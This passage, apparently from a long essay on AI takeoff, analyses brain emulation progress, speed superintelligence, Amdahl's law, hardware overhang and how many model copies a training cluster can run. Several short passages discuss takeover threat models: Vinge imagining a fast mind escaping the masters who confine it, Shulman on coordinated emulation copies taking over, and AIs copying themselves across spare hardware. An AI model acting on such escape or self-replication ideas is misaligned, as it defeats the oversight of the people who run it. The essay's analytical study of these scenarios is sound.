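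Hanson accepted that emulation would transform the economy but doubted that one project could take over the world. He expected information to leak and the leading project to be at most about a year ahead. Shulman replied that millions of copies of a few carefully chosen people would start with exactly the same aims and could act together in a way no company can. Hanson answered that even twins fight each other. Shulman later argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that competition would favour groups whose copies were willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. No emulations exist, so these claims have not been tested.

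Hanson expected engineers to make emulations hundreds or thousands of times cheaper to run by trying out shortcuts. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could do this without understanding the brain well enough to write an AI from scratch. If he was right, emulation would postpone the software problem, but engineers would still have to solve it before the takeoff could go very far.

### Blue Brain, the worm, the fly and the mouse

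Blue Brain started in 2005 with a small column of rat cortex and aimed to eventually model whole brains. Hanson praised the project for modelling some 10,000 neurons and 30 million synapses by December 2006. Then in 2009 its founder, Henry Markram, said that a human brain could be built within ten years. In 2015 the team published a reconstruction with 31,000 neurons, and a later model had about 4 million, roughly one for every 20,000 in a human brain. The project ended in December 2024.

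Markram's date was badly wrong, but Blue Brain provides little evidence about whether emulation can work. The team placed neurons of typical shapes in a block of simulated tissue and used rules to infer which ones would connect, rather than scanning an individual rat's brain and copying its wiring. The results showed that computers can run detailed models of many neurons, which was the part of the problem that hardware could solve.

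The roundworm *C. elegans* is a much better test because it has only 302 neurons, and researchers published its wiring diagram in 1986. Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for emulation at the electrophysiological level works out to 10¹¹ operations per second per human neuron. At that rate, emulating all 302 worm neurons would take about 3 × 10¹³ operations per second, less than a quarter of what Blue Gene/L could do in 2005. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to attempting an invertebrate emulation immediately.

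Yet nobody has produced a validated emulation of the worm. Zanichelli and colleagues reported that models of its nervous system and body reproduce some specific behaviours. But researchers have never recorded more than about half of the worm's neurons at once, so they can't check most of a model's internal activity, and faster computers would not help them do so.

Results from the fruit fly are more encouraging. In 2024 researchers published the wiring of a whole adult brain, with about 140,000 neurons, and the wiring of a male's brain and nerve cord followed in 2025. Models that combine the wiring with very simple rules for when a neuron fires have correctly predicted which circuits control feeding and grooming. This supports the central idea of emulation, that copying the parts and connections can reproduce what a brain does. Feeding and grooming are largely innate, though, and reproducing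 what a particular fly has learned would be harder.

The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. That is 0.2 per cent of the brain. Software traced the neurons, and people have checked its tracing of only a small fraction of them. Researchers have mapped a cubic millimetre of human cortex, about a millionth of the brain, and have fully checked 104 of its neurons.

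### Interpretation fell furthest behind

Scanning improved more slowly than computers did. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping a neuron cost $16,500 in the original worm project and costs about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. The cost halved roughly every five years over nearly forty years, while the cost of computing halved about every two. At $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace than zebrafish neurons.

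Interpretation is further behind, because money and time alone will not solve it. An electron microscope shows that one neuron touches another, but reveals little about the receptors and ion channels that determine how strongly the second neuron responds. Many combinations of these are consistent with the same wiring, and they can produce different behaviour. Researchers could narrow them down by recording the living brain and then mapping it, but very few datasets combine both for the same animal. The largest recordings in mice cover about a million neurons, around 1 per cent of the brain, and are usually too slow to detect individual pulses. Zanichelli and colleagues describe inferring function from structure as an unsolved problem.

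Hanson came closest to predicting this. He wrote in 2008 that models of each type of neuron part "may well take longer" than hardware or scans, though he saw no reason to expect the remaining types to be harder than those already modeled. Sandberg and Bostrom listed the modeling problem among their main uncertainties, but named computing power and money for scanning as the most likely causes of delay.

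The idea that hardware trends would set the date of emulation was therefore wrong about the mechanism. Computers have been powerful enough to emulate the worm for two decades, but the neuroscience is still lacking. Sandberg and Bostrom's dates remain useful as the earliest possible years, which is how they described them, and it is too early to judge either their mid-century forecast or Hanson's range. It is also untested whether a human brain can be emulated at all. If the neuron models do arrive last, computing will be plentiful by then, and Shulman's takeoff would be fastest under those conditions.

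The prediction that emulation would come before AI built from scratch looks wrong, since AI now does original mathematics and nobody has emulated a mouse brain. The reasoning behind the prediction also failed. Hanson and Yudkowsky compared emulation with AI that people would write by hand, from a few large insights and many small ones. Developers instead trained networks on human-written text, and so got much of the benefit Hanson wanted from porting human minds to computers. They reproduced much of what human minds can do without scanning a brain or first understanding how minds work. Yudkowsky was right that engineers would not copy the brain cell by cell, but he wrongly expected that they would have to understand intelligence first.

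Investment widened AI's lead over brain emulation. An AI system that is half as good as a person can still be worth selling, whereas a half-working emulation is probably worthless. In an exchange quoted in Issawiki's *Discontinuities in usefulness of whole brain emulation technology*, Hanson agreed with Yudkowsky that emulation quality would cross a very sharp threshold. Hanson had also predicted that most emulation projects would fail because few investors tolerate a decade of losses. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, while buyers spent $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025.

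AI is now helping brain research catch up. The latest programs for tracing neurons have cut key error rates by a factor of ten or more, so people have much less checking to do. If someone eventually emulates a human brain, AI will probably have done much of the work.

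## Superintelligence through speed alone

A speed superintelligence is a mind no cleverer than a human's that runs much faster. Vinge called this "weak superhumanity", and Bostrom called it "weak superintelligence". Engineers with a working emulation of a human brain could run it faster than the original. With enough hardware, the emulated person might experience two days, or two thousand, in each ordinary day. The same is true in principle of any program as capable as a person.

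Vinge thought that even a weakly superhuman mind would be very hard to confine. He imagined being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than he does. One week for them would be 19,000 years for him, so he would surely find a way out. But Vinge also doubted that speed could replace ability, and asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast, would reach any human insight after experiencing a thousand years.

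Minds can also be larger, better designed or more numerous, and Yudkowsky argued in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) that each has different effects. A chimpanzee has about a quarter of a human's cranial capacity, but can't do in four years what a human does in one. The AI theorist Ray Solomonoff, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), expected size to matter more than numbers, because two scientists have to explain their ideas to each other in words, whereas the parts of one large machine could share every detail of their thoughts. He therefore expected a machine with n times the capacity to do much more than n times as much science.

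One advantage of faster researchers over more researchers is that they shorten work whose steps have to happen in order. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) pointed out that nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine. Ten thousand extra researchers would still have to go through the steps in between, but researchers who think ten times as fast could do the thinking for those steps in a tenth of the time.

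### Neurons and transistors

The simplest argument for very fast minds is that processors are much faster than neurons. A neuron can fire at most about 1,000 times a second, while a processor takes billions of steps a second. A post on the forum LessWrong from about 2011, *subjective relativity time dilation and divergence*, used this difference to estimate how fast such a mind could think. If a brain needs about 1,000 neural steps for one second of thought, a circuit with the same design running at a billion steps a second would need only a millionth of a second. A mind running on it would experience a year every 30 seconds. To that mind, light would seem to travel at 300 metres per second, about as fast as a jet airliner, and a reply from the other side of the world would seem to take a couple of days.

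Yudkowsky illustrated how many steps a computer can take in sequence. If people had made one remark every five seconds for 150,000 years, the conversation would contain about 10¹² remarks. An ordinary processor of 2013 could perform a hundred times as many sequential operations in a day.

These figures are right for individual components, but a brain has separate physical machinery for every synapse, all working at once. A chip has far fewer arithmetic units than a large neural network has weights, so it must reuse each unit many times. Speeding up a whole mind therefore takes more computing power as well as faster switches. Using Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ operations per second for a brain, a millionfold speed-up needs 10²⁰ operations per second, about 45 times what the fastest supercomputer of 2026 can do.

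That computing power would also have to fit into a very small space. If thought runs a million times faster, the neuron's step shrinks from a thousandth of a second to a billionth. Light travels 30 centimetres in that time, so a signal could not cross a machine the size of a hall within one step. Sandberg (2018) noted that computing power still seems far from any fundamental limit, whereas communication has already reached one.

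### How fast today's models run

Language models are the first programs capable enough to be meaningfully compared with people. The table uses typical human speeds and the usual conversion of four tokens to three words.

| Activity | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| A person typing (40 words a minute) | 0.9 |
| A person speaking (150 words a minute) | 3 |
| A person reading (240 words a minute) | 5 |
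| A large model writing for one user | roughly 50 to 150 |
| Some smaller models on specialised chips | over 2,000 |

At 100 tokens a second, a model writes about 110 times as fast as a person types and 19 times as fast as a person reads. Models read faster than they write, because a chip can process all the words of an existing document at once. At 5,000 tokens a second, a model reads a 90,000-word book in 24 seconds, which takes a person more than six hours.

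The speed advantage is often smaller on whole tasks. Suppose a programming job takes a person eight hours, and a model needs 300,000 tokens to do it, including notes to itself and failed attempts. At 100 tokens a second, the writing takes 50 minutes, so the model is nearly ten times as fast. If it also has to wait two hours for test programs to run, it takes 2 hours 50 minutes and is less than three times as fast. A model that needs three million tokens would be slower than the person even without the wait.

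Some AI systems already do some human work faster than people can, but by factors of tens or hundreds at most, not a million. The design of the models explains much of the shortfall. A large model has around a hundred layers, each of which needs the output of the one before. At 100 tokens a second, the model completes about 10,000 layers a second, only ten times the maximum firing rate of a neuron. Each layer takes almost 200,000 cycles of the chip's clock.

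Most of those ticks go on waiting for the model's weights to arrive from memory, which sets a simple limit on how fast one copy can write:

tokens per second ≤ bytes read per second ÷ bytes of weights used per token.

A leading chip of 2025 reads about 8 × 10¹² bytes per second from memory. If a model uses 100 billion one-byte weights per token, the chip can generate at most 80 tokens a second for a single conversation. Its arithmetic units can perform 4.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and each token takes 2 × 10¹¹ operations, so they could in principle produce 22,500 tokens a second. The chip can therefore serve about 280 conversations at once with nearly the same memory traffic as one, but it can't use that extra capacity to speed up a single conversation.

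Engineers can raise the limit in several ways. One is to divide the weights among many chips, which read their shares at the same time but must exchange results after every layer. If each exchange takes 10 microseconds, a model with 100 layers needs at least a millisecond per token, so adding chips can't raise its speed above 1,000 tokens a second. Another is to keep the weights in memory on the processor, which is much faster but holds much less. A third is to use a small model to predict the next few tokens and the large one to check them all together. These methods have made single copies several times faster, usually at a higher cost per token.

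Bostrom wrote in 1998 that if hardware speed doubled after 18 months, the same AI would think twice as fast, and that a few more doublings would lead directly to weak superintelligence, even if nobody improved the software. At that rate, an AI would become about 100 times as fast in ten years. But the speed of a single copy depends on memory bandwidth, which has grown only about eightfold per decade. Bostrom was right that a given AI runs faster on newer chips, though wrong that its speed would keep pace with total computing power.

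Developers used most of the extra computing power for larger models and more copies, which made commercial sense. Once a chatbot writes faster than its customers can read, they value a better answer more than a quicker one, and developers earn more from a chip that serves hundreds of users than from one that runs a single very fast conversation. Speed is becoming more valuable as models work alone for hours, because nobody has to read along.

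Better software has probably increased speed more than hardware has, because when a model needs fewer weights for the same performance, the chip fetches less data for each token. Such improvements can make minds faster, but they have little to do with the doubling of chip speeds that Bostrom had in mind.

### The halving series

Comparing neurons with transistors suggests that machines have a fixed speed advantage. In Yudkowsky's 1996 argument, the advantage keeps growing because researchers run on the computers they design, so each doubling of speed takes half as long as the one before. The first doubling takes two years, and the whole infinite series takes four.

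Yudkowsky later restated this as an equation. Let y be the years of thinking that the researchers have done, by their own clock, since they began to run on computers, and let s be their speed compared with a human's. If s doubles with every two years of thinking, then

dy/dt = s = 2^(y/2).

The left side is how fast their time passes compared with ours. The solution is

s = 1 / (1 − t/T), where T = 2/ln 2 ≈ 2.9 years.

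The speed becomes infinite after 2.9 years rather than four, because here the researchers benefit from each small improvement immediately instead of waiting for a complete doubling.

Chalmers named this process the "speed explosion" and separated it from Good's intelligence explosion, since either could happen without the other. If they happened together, with each generation of machines taking two years of its own time to build a successor that was twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent, speed and intelligence would both pass every finite level within four years. Chalmers added that physical limits rule out infinite speed and intelligence, but that machines might far exceed human capacity before reaching those limits.

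Solomonoff had found a similar "infinity point" in 1985, but his model depended on more researchers rather than faster ones. He used two equations:

dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, including machines, and starts at 1. The computing power that a dollar buys is x, which also starts at 1. R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers, and R = 1 means that a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has. Solomonoff set A at 0.1733 so that human researchers alone would double x every four years. Combining the equations gives

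dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

The squared term makes the community grow faster as it gets larger, and c becomes infinite in a finite time. Solomonoff calculated that this takes 4.6 years if R is 1, 11 years if R is 0.1 and 21.5 years if R is 0.01. Cutting the budget to a hundredth therefore makes c take less than five times as long to become infinite.

Solomonoff estimated that 10,000 machines with the computing power of a human brain would cost $100 million in 2025, or $10,000 each. That forecast held up well, because at the end of 2025 $10,000 spent on AI chips bought about 9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, close to Carlsmith's central figure for the brain. Given capable enough software and a budget of $10 million a year, Solomonoff's equations put the infinity point, where research capacity becomes infinite, 11 years later. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, but thought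 a hundredfold increase was very likely by then.

Solomonoff assumed far too small a budget. By the end of 2025, buyers were spending on AI chips at a rate of $240 billion a year. On his other assumptions, that makes R about 2,400 and puts the infinity point six weeks after machines become as able as human researchers. No company can design and manufacture a new chip in six weeks. His equations omit this delay, so computing gets cheaper as soon as more researchers work on it.

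The halving series no longer reaches infinite speed in a finite time if each step includes even a short building time that doesn't shrink. For example, if the original two years consist of 18 months of thinking and six months of building and testing, and only the thinking speeds up, every later step still takes more than six months.

| Doublings completed | Speed compared with a human | Years, if everything speeds up | Years, with six months of building each time |
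|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.9 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 20 | about a million | 4.0 | 13.0 |

In the last column, speed no longer becomes infinite, because each doubling takes at least six months and growth settles into an ordinary exponential. Speed still rises a millionfold in 13 years, which would do little to reassure anyone worried about rapid change. But the six-month minimum is based on factories, and the real minimum might be higher, since a chip spends months in production and a new generation of manufacturing equipment takes years to develop.

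Yudkowsky had come to a similar view by 2013. He no longer expected faster hardware to be a key part of an intelligence explosion, because an AI could improve its own algorithms or spread to existing computers much sooner than it could get new chips from a factory.

### Using computers and running on them

The series also assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of thinking. William Kitchen, another contributor to the extropians list, questioned this in November 1996. He pointed out that chip designers already used computers to lay out circuits, check them for errors and simulate them, and that there were many more designers than before. The industry had kept up its two-year doublings with increasing effort. Kitchen expected intelligent machines to continue the existing curve, perhaps with a shorter but still constant doubling time.

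Whether progress accelerates depends on how much more thinking each doubling needs than the one before. Suppose each needs g times as much, while the researchers think twice as fast each time. Each doubling then takes g/2 times as long as the last. If g is 1, this is Yudkowsky's original series, which adds up to four years. If g is 1.5, the doublings take 2, 1.5, 1.125 years and so on, which adds up to eight years. If g is 2, every doubling takes two years, which is Kitchen's constant doubling time. If g is more than 2, progress slows down. The history of chips isn't enough by itself to determine g, because better tools and larger teams were both contributing at the same time.

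Yudkowsky replied to this kind of objection in 2008 with a thought experiment about Intel's engineers. In one version they had to work with computers from 1998. In the other they had computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, which they could use but not study. He guessed that neither change would matter much, and that the doubling time in Moore's law might go from 18 months to 17 or 19. He reasoned that computers were useful to the engineers, but that computing power was not what limited their progress.

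In the second half of the thought experiment, the engineers and everyone else in the economy are programs running on Intel's chips, and their robots speed up to match. When they get chips that are six doublings ahead, they think and work 64 times as fast, and outsiders see progress speed up 64-fold. Yudkowsky called this scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic". He meant it to show the difference between a tool that helps a little and a feedback loop in which every gain increases the rate of further gains.

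The scenario also allows for chips that stop improving. If human engineers would have been stuck for ten years, engineers running at 256 times human speed would be stuck for ten years of their own time, which is about two weeks of calendar time.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that engineers could not simulate modern chips on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky answered that Intel could link many old computers at a modest cost, though he conceded that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a problem. His guess of about one month either way was probably too small, since modern chip design relies heavily on simulation. But the distinction between using computers and running on them still holds. It is also a partial answer to Kitchen, because the help designers got from better tools in the past is weak evidence about what happens when the designers themselves speed up.

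In a 1998 discussion of Vinge's ideas, Hanson objected that progress had sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years, although human brains had not become any faster. He added that computers had become vastly faster over the past century, yet the rate of progress had barely risen. Hal Finney replied that computers might still be too small a part of the world's thinking power to have much effect, but he expected them to outgrow human brainpower within a few decades. Hanson answered that even an economy growing as fast as its computers would double only every two years or so, which might not be fast enough for what Vinge had described.

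Hanson's first point shows that progress can accelerate without faster minds, but not that faster minds would fail to accelerate it. His second point is about people with better tools, which is the first half of the Intel experiment. Neither point rules out a speed explosion, but they do remove one reason to believe in it. No past acceleration came from faster thinkers, so past accelerations can't show how large the effect of faster thinking would be.

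### Waiting for experiments

Research also includes work that faster thinking can't shorten. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 80 days of thinking and 20 days of waiting for experiments. If the researchers think 100 times as fast, the thinking takes 0.8 days and the whole project takes 20.8, so research is about 4.8 times as fast. In general, if thinking is a fraction p of the time and becomes k times as fast, the overall speed-up is

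1 / ((1 − p) + p/k).

Computer designers know this as Amdahl's law. If p, the share of research time spent thinking, is 80 per cent, even infinitely fast thinking makes research only five times as fast, and thinking 100 times as fast achieves nearly all of that gain. The result is very sensitive to p. If p is 99 per cent, thinking 100 times as fast makes research about 50 times as fast.

Yudkowsky noted that p varies between fields. Mathematicians are limited almost entirely by their own thinking. Particle physicists wait for accelerators and astronomers for telescopes, so doubling the speed of every astronomer's mind would just make them "twice as frustrated about telescope time". He argued that most fields are closer to mathematics than to astronomy, because most laboratories close at night, and somebody would keep the instruments running if they were the bottleneck.

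The argument from empty laboratories is weaker than it looks, because experiments can continue when no one is there. An empty laboratory does show that its instruments are not scarce. But a biologist's cells keep growing overnight, and the biologist needs the result to decide what to do next. AI's success in mathematics fits Yudkowsky's account, but it is equally well explained by the fact that computers can check proofs, which makes it easier to train AI on mathematics.

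Yudkowsky's better reply was that the 20 days of waiting would shrink. Researchers' thinking can't be sped up today, so there has been little reason to buy much faster laboratory equipment. If thinking became much faster, money would move to whatever was holding research back. Fast researchers could also choose their experiments more carefully and learn more from existing data. If they needed only half as many experiments, the project would take 10.8 days and run more than nine times as fast as before. Yudkowsky accepted that building new instruments takes time, which might slow the early stages of a takeoff.

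Yudkowsky then suggested a way around the delay. He wrote that if an AI could work out protein structures by thought alone, molecular nanotechnology was likely to follow very soon and provide fast new tools. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem of predicting single protein structures in 2020. Six years later, nobody has molecular nanotechnology. This is evidence against "very soon", although he was imagining a superintelligence that would also design the proteins. AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had determined over several decades, so it did not solve the problem by thought alone either.

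AI researchers face a special version of the delay because their experiments run on computers. The LessWrong post on subjective time pointed out that faster hardware would not make computers seem faster to a mind running on it, because the mind would speed up too. If the mind thinks 100 times as fast as a person, a three-month training run feels like 25 years, and moving both to faster chips would shorten the run without making the wait feel shorter.

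### A fast society seen from inside

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, imagined a society of software people in a virtual world and asked what such a speed-up would be like for them. If extra computing power sped up the people and their surroundings equally, they would notice nothing, and any problem they found hard would stay hard. They would notice the change only if they could observe the outside world, which would seem to slow down. If their speed rose along Yudkowsky's curve, they would experience an endless future within a few years of outside time.

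For a while, outsiders could record events in the virtual world and replay them slowly, falling further behind as they did so. Eventually they could not record fast enough, and the activity might look to them like random noise. Hutter concluded that a speed explosion need not be an intelligence explosion, since insiders may notice no change and outsiders may be unable to recognise any intelligence in what they see.

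The effect of a speedup depends on whether the thinker or its environment speeds up. Hutter reasoned that if only the thinker speeds up, it can consider each observation for longer but receives fewer observations per hour of its own thought, so its decisions become better reasoned but less well informed. If only the environment speeds up, the thinker gets more information before each decision but has less time to digest it. An AI scientist waiting for a slow laboratory is in the first position, so it gains less from each further increase in its own speed.

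Hutter also considered whether intelligence has an upper limit. A perfect player of noughts and crosses, for example, can improve only by making the same moves sooner. If people were already close to such a limit, which Hutter doubted, machines could surpass them only in speed and access to information. Outsiders could then follow everything by replaying the recordings slowly enough.

A speed-up that insiders can't feel would still matter to people outside. A society that lives through a century in each of our years could send out a century's worth of mathematics and software every year. Its medicines and machines would come more slowly, because someone must still test and build them in the physical world.

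## Hardware overhang and sudden takeoff

Spare computing power can make one mind run faster, but using it to run more copies at ordinary speed is easier. Shulman and Sandberg's 2010 argument depends on how much spare power there would be when human-level AI first appeared.

If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI needs about the largest computer its makers can afford. Sandberg was thinking of future equivalents of Google's servers or of Sequoia, a supercomputer IBM was building for an American weapons laboratory. If computing power doubles every two years, the makers can run two copies of the AI after two years and four after four years.

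Suppose software is the bottleneck, and the breakthrough comes 20 years after the hardware is good enough. Computing power has doubled ten times by then, so a budget that would have run one copy of the AI runs 1,024 on the first day. After 40 years, it would run about a million. People who expect the software breakthrough early should therefore expect a gradual takeoff, and those who expect it late should expect a very sharp one. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg thought it hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that was both late and smooth.

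Sandberg considered the late version more dangerous. After decades of disappointment, most societies would be unprepared, and whoever had the AI first would be tempted to compromise on safety to keep the lead. He suggested working on AI software sooner, speeding up brain emulation, or even slowing Moore's law, though he doubted anyone would want to.

The argument has two weak points. If insights come one after another, as Sandberg suspected, a thousand copies of an AI researcher might not speed them up much. The argument also assumes the software arrives all at once. If AI improves in many small steps, developers can use the available hardware at each step, and even a late takeoff could be smooth.

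In 2012, Muehlhauser and Salamon called the spare hardware a "computing overhang" and imagined AIs copying themselves across it until they outnumbered people. That would take a lot of hardware even now. If each copy needs Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations per second, eight billion copies need 8 × 10²³. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) puts shipments of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 at the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100s, or about 2 × 10²¹ operations per second. That is enough for 20 million copies. Eight billion would need 400 times as many chips, although shipments had doubled since the previous quarter.

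### Three meanings of overhang

People now use the word for several different situations. *Taboo "compute overhang"*, a post that found no agreed definition, advises writers to avoid the term or define it every time. Three meanings matter here:

- Hardware waiting for an idea. This is Shulman and Sandberg's meaning, and AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses it too.
- A training cluster that can run copies. When developers finish training a model, they can use the same computers to run it many times over.
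- Hardware piling up during a pause. If developers stop training larger models while chips keep improving, they can make a bigger jump when they start again.

Evidence for one of these often doesn't support the others. For example, a training cluster can run many copies of the model it trained even if no chips were sitting idle beforehand.

### How many copies a training cluster can run

Take a model with 10¹¹ weights, trained on 10¹³ tokens. By the rule for training compute, that costs

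6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

A cluster that does this in 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, performs about 7.7 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. Writing one token takes 2 × 10¹¹ operations. If running the model is as efficient as training it, the cluster produces about 3.9 million tokens a second, enough for about 390,000 copies writing ten tokens a second each.

The size of the model makes no difference to this result, because a larger model costs proportionally more both to train and to run. If D is the number of training tokens and T is the training time, the cluster can write

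6ND / (2N × T) = 3D / T tokens per second.

In the time it took to train the model, the cluster can generate three times as much text as the model trained on. A developer who trains on ten times as much text in the same 90 days needs a cluster ten times as large, which can then run ten times as many copies.

Running a model usually uses chips less efficiently than training it, mainly because of memory. Each copy needs stored notes on the text it has read, and the chip has to fetch them again for every new token. About 430 Nvidia B300 chips, working at 40 per cent of their top speed on 8-bit numbers, could do the training run in this example. Each chip has 270 billion bytes of memory, and the weights take up 100 billion of them. If a copy is working with 100,000 tokens of text and needs 100,000 bytes of notes for each token, its notes take up 10 billion bytes, so only 17 copies fit on a chip.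 The chip can read its whole memory about 30 times a second, so each copy writes about 30 tokens a second. The cluster runs about 7,300 copies and produces 220,000 tokens a second, 6 per cent of the simple estimate. With shorter texts or more compact notes, the total would be much closer to that estimate.

One copy of a model may also do more or less work than one person. At full efficiency the cluster writes 3.3 × 10¹¹ tokens a day. If a model needs three million tokens to do what a person does in a working day, counting notes and failed attempts, the cluster could do the daily work of 110,000 people. When the model works with long texts, that falls to about 6,300. Developers also need the cluster to serve customers and train the next model, so they would rarely use all of it this way.

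The formula for training also omits reinforcement learning. Developers now spend much of their training compute letting a model attempt problems and reinforcing what works, so many copies are already running before training ends.

Even the lower figures undermine half of the 2010 argument. Shulman and Sandberg expected that an AI at the limit of what its makers could afford would leave no hardware for more copies. That would follow if running the AI took most of the computing power. But training turned out to take far more than running a copy, so developers can use all their hardware to train a model and still run thousands of copies as soon as training ends.

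A comment on AI Impacts' blog concludes that a single training run could take the world from nobody having a given ability to anyone with the weights running many copies of a model that has it. That is true of the ability itself, but how sudden the change is depends on how much better the new model is than the last one, which could also be run in many copies. If the last model could do 90 per cent of a job and the new one can do 92 per cent, the new copies change little, unless the extra 2 per cent lets the model work without supervision, in which case they could change a great deal.

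### Modern programs on old machines

Running a modern program on an old computer can show whether the hardware was good enough before the software was. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) approximated this test for chess. It limited the number of positions that Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, could examine, to imitate slower machines. It then used ten thousand simulated games against slower versions of Stockfish 8 and older programs to measure how much strength the program lost.

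Stockfish running at 68 MIPS, about the speed of a 486 desktop computer from 1994, was still as strong as Kasparov had been. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, had about 44,000 times as much computing power by Moravec's figures. Compared with other programs on ordinary computers, the newer methods gave a smaller advantage, equivalent to 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, or about ten years of hardware progress.

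A follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, gave the same ten-year estimate. The gap was smaller on the slowest machines, because no method can do much with very few operations. The neural-network chess program Leela Chess Zero did worse than Stockfish on old hardware, needing about twice the computing power to reach the same level on a 200-megahertz Pentium.

The experiment somewhat overstates what the old machines could do. It kept memory constant, but contributors to a forum thread, *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !*, recalled that a typical 486 had only 4 to 8 million bytes of memory. More importantly, Stockfish's developers improved it by playing enormous numbers of test games on modern computers. A programmer in 1994 could have run the finished program but would have struggled to develop it, because the improvements depended partly on better hardware.

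There is similar evidence for neural networks. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a digit-reading network from 1989 and trained it with modern techniques. With the same network size and training images, it made about 60 per cent fewer errors. The original had taken three days to train, so a 1989 workstation could have trained the improved version too. But much larger gains needed more data and a bigger network, and therefore faster computers.

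LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* supports the idea of an overhang with a figure from a 2010 report by the US president's science advisers. Between 1988 and 2003, the time needed to solve a benchmark production-planning problem fell by a factor of 43 million. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000. If AI software improved as much as those algorithms overnight, existing computers could run tens of thousands of times as many copies of an AI. But the planning algorithms improved over 15 years, and users got the benefit gradually.

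### Developers used up the slack on the way

Neural networks did use only a small fraction of the available hardware in 2012. Sequoia, then the world's fastest supercomputer, performed 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second and could in principle have trained AlexNet in about half a minute. Ten years later the fastest supercomputer, Frontier, would have needed about 105 days for a training run on the scale of GPT-4's. The comparison is rough, because supercomputer rankings measure speed using more precise arithmetic than AI needs. Still, the ratio of the computation in the largest training runs to the speed of the fastest supercomputer grew about 300,000-fold in a decade.

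*Taboo "compute overhang"* suggests defining an overhang by how quickly the largest training runs could be scaled up. By that definition, the overhang was enormous in 2012, and developers have since used up most of it. In *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), Steve Newman writes that building a leading model costs billions of dollars and that only five companies have been able to afford it. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

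Newman uses the word "overhang" to describe the state of the whole economy just before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for games, and could easily switch to making chips for AI. Vast amounts of text were already digital, and most office work was done on computers. Newman writes that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022, but a chart in the same essay shows it doubling every seven months, which would give less than 200-fold growth. Either figure is far more than better chips alone could have provided.

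Those gaming chips were a hardware overhang in Shulman and Sandberg's sense. If the average chip performed 10¹³ operations per second, a year's production could have run ten million minds by Moravec's estimate. But the chips were of little use for training a mind, because they were scattered across people's homes, and each had too little memory for a large model and a slow connection to the others.

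There was an overhang, but it did not produce a sudden takeoff. Developers used the spare hardware to build better chatbots and coding assistants years before any model came close to replacing a researcher. The 2010 argument depended on useful hardware sitting idle until AI reached human level, which is unlikely when developers can profit from every improvement below that level.

AI may also run out of existing manufacturing capacity to expand into. Newman cites a forecast that AI would take more than half of computer memory production in 2026 and 69 per cent in 2027, and the conventional view that by 2030 it will use most of the world's advanced chip production. After that, AI could grow only as fast as new factories are built.

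### How fast an ability gets cheaper

Copies also multiply because each one gets cheaper to run. Epoch AI's "AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology" (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall that was much faster than the average.

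Estimates vary widely with the test and the level of performance:

| Source | What it measured | Fall in cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | A given benchmark score | About 13-fold |
| *The Price of Progress* (2025) | A given benchmark score | 5- to 10-fold |
| *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* | A given score on programming tests | About 64-fold |
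| Earlier Epoch AI analysis | Mostly science and general knowledge | 9- to 900-fold |

In one case behind the programming estimate, the price of matching GPT-4's June 2023 score fell from about 60 cents to 0.14 cents. Benchmarks probably exaggerate the trend, because developers can tune a small model to do well on a test without making it as useful as the large model it matches. Prices reflect competition and profit margins as well as the computing used.

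Even so, the slower estimates are far above the rate Shulman and Sandberg expected, which was that an early takeoff would at first grow about as fast as Moore's law. At 13-fold a year, the number of copies a developer can run on a fixed budget doubles about every three months, so 390,000 copies at the start would become about five million a year later. That is slower than the overnight jump of the software-limited case, but much faster than the hardware-limited case, where the number doubles every two years.

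Copies can also spread beyond data centres. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics card lag the frontier by a year or less on several measures. If that holds for models that can do a person's job, anyone with a gaming computer could run one about a year after the first appeared. Meanwhile, the newest models keep getting more expensive to use, so they are scarce even though models that match last year's are cheap to run.

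### Scarce and idle chips in 2026

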